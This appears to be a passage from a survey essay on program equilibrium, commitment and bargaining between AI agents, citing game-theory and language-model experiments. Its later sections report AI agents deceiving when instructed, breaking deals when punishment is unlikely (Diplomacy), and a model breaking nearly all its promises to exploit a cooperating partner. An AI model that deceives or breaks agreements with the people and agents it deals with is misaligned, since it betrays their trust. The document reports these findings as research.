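Under (4, 4), however, Ann gains by cheating about a quarter of the time. Bob's program bases its move on one simulated choice, so it can't distinguish a program that cheats occasionally from an honest one, and it punishes her only in proportion to how often she cheats. With a very small ε, simple copying can sustain a deal only if Ann gets at least about 5.5 and Bob at least about 1.5. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky terms meet both minimums, but the egalitarian terms do not. The exact-copy program could sustain all three.

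With three parties, the chain of runs becomes a tree. If each program runs both of the others except with probability ε = 0.05, every run starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never end. A program could instead run one opponent chosen at random, but then it may lack the information to punish the right one.

Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which a program that sees a player defect may not be able to tell whether she is breaking the agreement or punishing someone who did. Each player gets 6 if all three cooperate. If only the second player defects, she gets 11. The other two can hold her to 5 if the third player also defects and the first takes 3 from her. But when the first player's program sees the second player defect in a simulation, she may be punishing the third player for defecting earlier. Taking 3 from her would then give 11 to the third player, who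 defected first.

Their solution is a shared source of random numbers. All the programs use it to decide how deep the simulations go, so each program can simulate all the others and the simulations still end. This also lets the programs look back over several simulated rounds. With shared randomness, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimum the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that exact copies can.

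Programs that use simulation can cooperate with programs that use proof. For example, the first kind of proof program searches for a proof that if it performs, the other program will too. Oesterheld's program either performs outright or simulates the other program and copies what it does, so the proof exists and both perform. Neither can cooperate with an exact-copy program, which breaks the deal with any program that isn't identical to it.

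### Which terms can programs keep?

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. Apart from restrictions to ensure that the programs halt, a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs if and only if the parties can produce those payoffs by choosing their actions independently and each party gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

The folk theorem for repeated games requires patient players, but the one for readable programs applies to a single dealing. When Ann and Bob dealt every year with a discount factor of 0.35, they could not keep any constant deal. With readable programs, they can keep (6, 3), (7.2, 2.4) or even (11, 0.5), even if they never meet again.

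Oesterheld's example of a lopsided equilibrium is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either takes $1 or gives the other $3. The first player's program always gives and the second's gives 60% of the time, so the first player gets $1.80 on average and the second gets $3.40. The first player would rather give less often, but if he submits any other program, the second player's program always takes the $1, leaving the first player with at most $1.

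Programs can also enforce extortion. In the conflict described earlier, where each could raid or burn the other's stores, suppose Ann demands that Bob submit a particular program that does nothing. Her own program raids him if he complies and burns his stores if he submits any other program. Bob loses 3 by complying. If he resists, he loses 5 and can recover only 1 by raiding her, so he does better to comply. This is a program equilibrium, even though it leaves Bob worse off than if he and Ann had never interacted.

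Code therefore solves the compliance problem, but Ann and Bob must still agree on the terms. Exact-copy programs add a risk, because if Ann's program is written for (8, 2) and Bob's for (6, 3), neither program will carry out its side of the deal.

### Keeping a secret until the other side commits

So far Ann and Bob have known each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider parties with private information. In their example, two countries are on the verge of war over a territory, and only Country 2 knows how strong its own army is. Country 1 offers a division of the territory, and they fight if Country 2 refuses.

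Suppose, with invented numbers, that the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting a war, whoever wins. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it will accept 0.6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If Country 1 offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when Country 2 is weak and gets 0.2 on average from a war when Country 2 is strong. The low offer is better if Country 1 thinks the chance of weakness is above one third. A strong Country 2 then refuses, and the two countries lose a total of 0.2 by fighting.

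Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then know where to attack. Without that knowledge, it wouldn't target the weak point, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So a strong Country 2 may prefer to refuse inspectors and fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is *conditional disclosure*. Country 2's program reveals the information only if Country 1's program is committed to the agreed division and won't exploit what it learns. They prove that this makes every efficient outcome possible in equilibrium, as long as each party, knowing only its own private information, expects to do at least as well as it would if the others punished it. Earlier theorems without conditional disclosure also required that no party could gain by lying about its private information,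 which ruled out some efficient outcomes.

Their working version extends Oesterheld's simulation program. It usually checks that the others disclose and cooperate, but sometimes does its own part without checking. A cheat can exploit this a little. Their bound on the gain is about 0.24 if the largest possible payoff is 12 and ε is 0.01.

### Gauthier's agents in code

The proof and simulation programs behave much like transparent constrained maximisers. The exact-copy program cooperates with far fewer partners, since it rejects programs that would keep the agreement but whose code differs from its own.

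Reading each other's code can give agents a large advantage on Gauthier's test for translucent agents, which compares the chance p that two constrained agents recognise each other with the chance q that a cheat exploits a constrained agent. For the simulation program with an ε of 0.05, p is 1 and q is 0.05, so p/q is 20. With the payoffs used in the laboratory, constraint is then the better choice once more than about 5% of the population is constrained. The odds ratio for Brosig's subjects kept p/q below 2.6.

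These programs also perform for an opponent that always performs. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would cheat such an opponent, and Filan wishes Oesterheld's program did too. Oesterheld replies that a program that seems naive may be a test. Its author might have chosen at random between it and a second program that performs only for opponents that treat the naive one well, so an opponent that cheats the naive program would lose the second program's cooperation.

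Program equilibrium differs from Gauthier's theory mainly at the last move. Parfit asked why Ann should keep her promise once her disposition to cooperate has led Bob to do his part. The question doesn't arise for a simple program, which carries out its instructions without reconsidering them. Program equilibrium therefore supports the claim that a visible disposition to cooperate is worth having, but it doesn't show that a rational agent who could still reconsider ought to act on that disposition.

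It also removes a distinction Gauthier wanted to keep. Under his 1990s test, Ann should keep her promises but should not carry out a threat that has failed. A program will do either if it is written to do so.

### Is it the code that will run?

All this assumes that the code Bob reads is the code that determines what Ann does. If she can show him a cooperative program and run a different one, they are back in the original dilemma. DiGiovanni and Clifton say this is an obstacle to using their program in practice.

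Bob needs assurance that the program he inspected is the one that will run, and that Ann cannot replace or override it afterwards. Its output must also control the real goods or money, because otherwise Ann could keep the harvest even if her program outputs "perform". The program must also be unable to distinguish a simulation from the real dealing, or it could perform in the first and cheat in the second, so DiGiovanni and Clifton's design hides from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is.

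A smart contract, a program that runs on a shared computer network and can move money held there, might meet these conditions for payments. Meeting them for farm labour or an army would be harder. Reading a program's code may also reveal private information that the program was supposed to protect. One of DiGiovanni and Clifton's suggestions is to put copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but report only the agreed outputs. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

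DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that this needs no mediator, since the agents and their copies make all the decisions. But both parties have to trust the box. It does part of the job of Nash's umpire, although it never has to judge who broke the agreement or what the terms meant.

### Programs that language models write

Until recently, research on program games was almost entirely theoretical. Language models make experiments easier because they can read and write code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models could read it. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They ran the strategies to find the right answers. To prevent models from relying on descriptive names, they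 also tested versions with every name scrambled.

| Model | Correct with original names | Correct with scrambled names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 41.5% |

Scrambling had little effect, which suggests that the better models were following the logic of the code. They made more mistakes on strategies that used randomness, as Oesterheld's program does. Newer models would probably score higher. But the test covered only how a strategy treats an unconditional cooperator, and nobody had written the strategies to deceive a reader. An agent choosing whom to trust would face programs whose authors had reason to disguise them.

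In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi-K2 write programs that could read their opponents' code. Each program played ten rounds of either a prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. The model then received the opponent's code and the results and wrote a new program, continuing until it had written ten versions. The researchers repeated this process ten times. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

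The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents, and both they and the payoff maximisers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated how the population would change if more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a wholly cooperative population was stable, and so was a wholly deceptive one. In the coin game, the payoff maximisers took over.

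These results are weak evidence on whether readable code can replace an enforcer. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they came to rely on simple strategies like tit-for-tat, which respond to an opponent's past moves. Each game had ten rounds, so reciprocity alone can explain the cooperation. A single-round game would be a more direct test, because a program could protect itself against a cheat only by reading the opponent's code.

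Readable policies don't always lead to cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a study by Hutter in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to improve one agent's code while the other's stays fixed, with the agents taking turns. The model revises the code using the payoffs and the results of software tests. The researchers report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. The main difficulty in coordination games is settling on matching actions, so success in them doesn't show that the method would keep an agent from breaking a deal like Ann and Bob's.

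## Do AI agents settle on common terms and keep them?

Suppose Ann and Bob each have an AI agent bargain for them, and different companies trained the agents. Ann's agent considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky terms fair and insists on 7.2 for her. Bob's considers the Nash terms fair and insists on 3 for him. Meeting both demands would require u + 2v to be 13.2, but it can't exceed 12. If neither agent gives way, Ann and Bob get nothing, even though neither agent has broken its word or asked for more than it thinks fair.

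### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, produced this failure in small learning agents, before language-model agents were common. In their simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Bach gives the largest total payoff, Stravinsky gives the most equal payoffs, and tossing a coin to choose between them gives the largest product of expected payoffs. Neither player can gain by cheating, so any failure to cooperate comes from disagreement or poor coordination.

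The researchers trained agents with methods known to produce cooperation, then paired agents from separate training runs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated with these strangers. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with strangers trained on the same standard of fairness and much worse with strangers trained on a different one. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, some agents mistook a partner's different standard for defection and punished it, so a threat meant to deter cheating can start a conflict between two agents that are both trying to be fair.

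Stastny and colleagues addressed this problem with an agent that accepts several standards. If its partner seems to follow a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its own list, and it punishes only actions it still counts as defection. These agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common. If Ann's and Bob's agents each accepted both standards and picked again after every clash, they would clash once on average before settling on the same one.

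But if only Ann's agent is flexible, the two agents always end up at (6, 3), and Ann loses 1.2. Stastny and colleagues consider this trade-off between flexibility and vulnerability to exploitation fundamental. It gives each owner a reason to make their agent stubborn, but if both do, the agents get nothing.

Both parties could instead take their terms from a single system that proposes a division. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) trained such a system in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*. Models that learn from records of human negotiations tend to copy people's habit of settling early for poor deals. Singh and colleagues' model refines random noise into a proposal, and in the last steps it adjusts the proposal towards a larger product of the parties' gains. It reached 99.45% of the best possible score on artificial problems, but 88.67% and 54.24%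 on two collections of human negotiations.

They also report 100% "compliance" with individual rationality, meaning that every proposal gave each party at least as much as its outside option. It doesn't mean that anyone kept a deal. A party that prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky terms has no obvious reason to consult a system built to find the Nash terms.

### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

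The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way for an agent to be flexible without rewarding people who exploit it. If Ann asks for 6, which Bob thinks fair, his agent accepts. It accepts any higher demand u with a probability just under 6/u, which is about 83% if she demands 7.2. She can then expect slightly less than 6 on average, so she gains nothing by demanding more than Bob thinks fair.

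| Bob's response to a demand of 7.2 | Ann's expected payoff | Bob's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always accept | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Accept 83% of the time | 5.98 | 1.99 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 |

If Ann only pretended to believe in the Kalai-Smorodinsky terms, she now has no reason to pretend. If she sincerely believes in them and won't ask for less, she and Bob lose the deal about one time in six. That is much better than losing it every time, but Bob would have been better off accepting.

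The result also depends on who makes the offer. If Bob proposes (6, 3) and Ann's agent follows the same rule, it accepts with a probability just under 2.4/3, or 80%, because she thinks his fair share is 2.4. Ann can then expect just under 4.8 and Bob just under 2.4. Both do worse than they would under either (6, 3) or (7.2, 2.4), whoever proposes.

Bob's agent needs to know how Ann values the possible deals, but it doesn't have to compare her utility with his. Ann's agent has to know about the rule before it makes a demand. It also has to believe that Bob's agent will refuse, which is the hardest condition to meet. Once Ann has demanded 7.2, Bob gets 2.4 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so refusing is like carrying out a threat that has failed, which Gauthier's 1990s test rules out. A program whose code Ann can read could commit Bob to the rule, but she would also need to check that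 its random numbers are really random.

### Making disagreement cheaper

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, try to reduce the damage the disagreement does without resolving it. In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or give it up, with or without an army. Raising an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so both representatives will raise one. If both then demand the desert, there is a war and each country gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

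The countries could instead tell their representatives to raise no armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives would face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have clashed with armies, they now clash without them, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The countries' payoffs from every other outcome stay the same, so neither country can do worse, whatever the representatives would have done. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore call the change a *safe Pareto improvement*. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

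This assumes that the representatives ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play any two games with the same structure in the same way. The countries must also be able to see each other's instructions, and those instructions must bind the representatives as a contract would. This last requirement is hard to meet, because a country that secretly raised an army would get 5 and leave the other with −5.

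Ann and Bob could use the same method if failed talks would otherwise lead to raids, which leave them at (−1, −2). They would commit not to raid, but tell their agents to bargain as if raids would follow. If the agents then clashed over 7.2 and 3, Ann and Bob would end up at (0, 0). Neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness or give up bargaining power. But each would gain by raiding once the talks had failed, so somebody or something has to enforce the commitment.

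It is also hard to prove that an agent values outcomes as its owner claims. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using only commitments that others can check afterwards, so that a court or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce them. The parties agree in advance what they will do after each possible pair of announcements. They then play a *token game*, in which they only announce their moves, and afterwards take the actions they agreed on for that pair.

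*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the parties. In one example, a game of chicken, each player can dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing, so the second player would never concede without a payment.

| Announcements | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
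| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first player announces "dare", the second concedes and the first gives her 3 of his 8. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. They can sign this agreement even if each is certain that the other would have swerved.

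In tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements larger and more common. They also made it harder to choose one, because most games with any safe improvement have several, and the parties may prefer different ones. Choosing among them is another bargaining problem, although if the parties fail to agree, they play the original game.

Another danger is that agents will demand more if they know that a clash will do them little harm. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers programs that renegotiate after a clash, in a scheme that leaves neither party worse off than if it had fully given in. Ann would have got 6 by giving in to Bob, and he would have got 2.4 by giving in to her, so the scheme guarantees them at least those amounts. If Ann had instead demanded 9, leaving 1.5 for Bob, the scheme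 would still guarantee her 6 but would guarantee him only 1.5. So she risks nothing by raising her demand, and she may gain if he gives in.

Bob's agent should therefore agree to renegotiate only if Ann's demand is no higher than it would have been without his agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, calls this condition *participation independence*. To check it, Bob's agent has to work out what Ann's agent would have demanded if his had not agreed. The group's research agenda treats the need for such checks as an open problem, along with what happens when one side commits first. It also describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either has seen the other's commitment, so that neither successor can accept less. In the group's informal experience, current models reason poorly about safe Pareto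 improvements even after extensive explanation, so agents may not discover these methods on their own.

### Breaking deals in Diplomacy

The agents discussed so far failed to agree on terms. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that reached agreements and could then break them. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. They negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and nothing they say is binding.

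The agents simulated how the next turn might go under various deals and used the Nash bargaining solution to choose one. Agents that negotiated and kept their deals did better than agents that couldn't communicate. The researchers then introduced agents that broke deals. One kind ignored its agreements. A second kind assumed that its partner would keep the deal and chose its own best move accordingly, as a straightforward maximiser would. Both did better than the honest negotiators, the second by a wide margin.

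Two defences reduced this advantage. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a deal with them. Others changed their goals and tried to damage the culprit, which worked better. When the researchers trained a deal-breaking agent over many games against these punishers, it learned to keep more than 99.7% of its deals. It broke the rest mostly late in the game, when it had a lot to gain and the victim could do little to retaliate.

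The theory of repeated dealings predicts this behavior from a selfish agent facing a credible punishment, even if the agent has no attachment to keeping promises. However, the designers made the punishers willing to punish, and agents free to forgive a cheat might do so. The Diplomacy agents also exchanged deals in a fixed format, so they had little room to misunderstand what they had agreed.

### Contracts between language models

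Language models can negotiate in ordinary sentences, which leaves more room for misunderstanding. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cross a board of coloured squares. A player uses up a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each has two green. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing. On some boards neither player can finish without the other's chips. The researchers told every model to be selfish and to cooperate only if doing so would strictly benefit it.

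In the main version of the game, a player can promise to give its partner the chips needed for some later moves. When the partner reaches a square and asks for the chip, the player can refuse. The researchers compared these promises with three kinds of contract that the models could negotiate before the game began. Players could still make promises when contracts were available.

| Arrangement | What enforces it | Both players finished | Promises not fulfilled |
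| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promises only | Nothing | 60% | 32% |
| Programmatic contract for squares | The game's code | 79% | 29% |
| Natural-language contract for squares | A judge model, then the game's code | 57% | 33% |
| Programmatic contract for points | The game's code | 62% | 30% |

The last column covers only the promises, because the agents could not choose to break a contract. Under a programmatic contract for squares, a judge model turns the negotiated terms into a structured list, and both players confirm it. The code then transfers each chip when it is due, and a player who has run out of chips scores zero. Under a natural-language contract, the conversation is the contract. The judge rereads it before each move and decides whether it covers that move. If it does, the code transfers the chip. Under a contract for points, the code moves up to 20 points from one player to the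 other if a player reaches the goal.

The 79% is therefore evidence that enforcement helps these models, and tells us little about whether they would keep an agreement without it. The promises are better evidence, and the models differed greatly in how they treated them. Playing against copies of themselves without a contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to fulfil 1% of its promises, GPT-4.1 23% and Qwen-3-30B 94%. (All six models date from 2025, so these figures don't describe the strongest agents of late 2026.)

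Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on boards where each player needed the other. The table shows how many promises each side kept without a contract.

| First mover and second mover | Kept by first mover | Kept by second mover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 43 of 55 | 41 of 41 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 54 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 6 of 22 | 0 of 31 |
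| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 6 of 102 | 34 of 43 |

None of the three models behaved consistently like Gauthier's constrained maximiser. GPT-4.1 failed to keep about a quarter of its promises to Haiku, which kept every promise it made. Yet when Qwen moved first, GPT-4.1 kept most of its promises to Qwen, which kept hardly any of its own. Qwen used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped helping. In those games Qwen scored 51.5 on average and GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. With a programmatic contract for squares, they scored 65.2 and 48.5, so enforcement benefited both models, even though Qwen had been exploiting GPT-4.1 without it.

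### The terms the models chose

The models agreed to a contract 86% of the time, but the terms depended on what the contract was about. On boards where only one player needed help, 49% of contracts for squares still gave both players the same number of squares. The stronger player gained little from such terms, much like the human subjects who made too little use of a strong disagreement payoff. Contracts for points were far less equal, and 39% of them on these boards promised points to only one player. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player asked for all 20 of the other's finishing points and settled for 18.

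When GPT-4.1 could see the other player's position, chips and best route, the stronger side negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when it couldn't. The stronger side seems to have used its bargaining power more fully when it could see how badly its partner needed help.

The 86% may overstate how easily agents from different developers would agree, because in most of these games a model negotiated with a copy of itself. The agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments also coordinated well with partners from their own training run, but had trouble coordinating with agents from outside it.

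### Unwilling, unable or mistaken?

An agent may fail to do its part because it refuses, can't, or has misunderstood the agreement. Wyse and colleagues count a promise as broken whether the player refused or had run out of the right chips. Refusal probably explains most broken promises, since each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and the shortest route takes only six moves. Qwen's 96 broken promises to GPT-4.1 as first mover came from 20 games, so some are probably repeated refusals of the same request.

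Even when an agent keeps a promise, we can't tell why from its behavior alone. One model said it paid so that its partner would pay for the model's later moves, which is the prudence Hobbes recommended. A harder test comes when one player controls the last squares before the goal and may no longer need the other. Without a contract, players in that position failed to pay 30% of the time. So these models often paid when they had little left to gain, even though they were told to be selfish and each chip was worth 5 points to them. With a contract for points, which often gave them a stake in their partner's success, they failed to pay 21% of the time.

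Misunderstanding explains more of the trouble with natural-language contracts. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished in 46% of games with a natural-language contract, 61% with promises alone and 79% with a programmatic contract. Unwillingness to honour the terms can't explain the gap between the two kinds of contract, because the code carried out both. The natural-language terms were also no less generous, as both kinds covered about 1.3 squares per player. Players still needed further promises to get the remaining chips, but they proposed fewer than half as many with natural-language contracts as with programmatic ones. When a model with a natural-language contract declined to trade, it cited the contract as its reason 94% of the time, so the models seem to have treated an incomplete contract as if it were enough.

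Of 1,155 moves that the judge model approved under natural-language contracts, it approved three by mistake, each time confusing a square with a nearby one. These three errors don't include moves that it wrongly refused to cover, which could also have kept a player from the goal.

The models also made mistakes during the negotiations. In one, a copy of GPT-4.1 offered a red chip for a blue square. The other copy corrected it but claimed that it could reach the goal alone, which was impossible on that board. It may have been bluffing or may have misread the board. To tell the difference, an experimenter could privately ask each agent what it needs and what it owes before asking whether it will keep the agreement. Enforcement can make an unwilling agent carry out a contract, but it does so even when the contract is mistaken.
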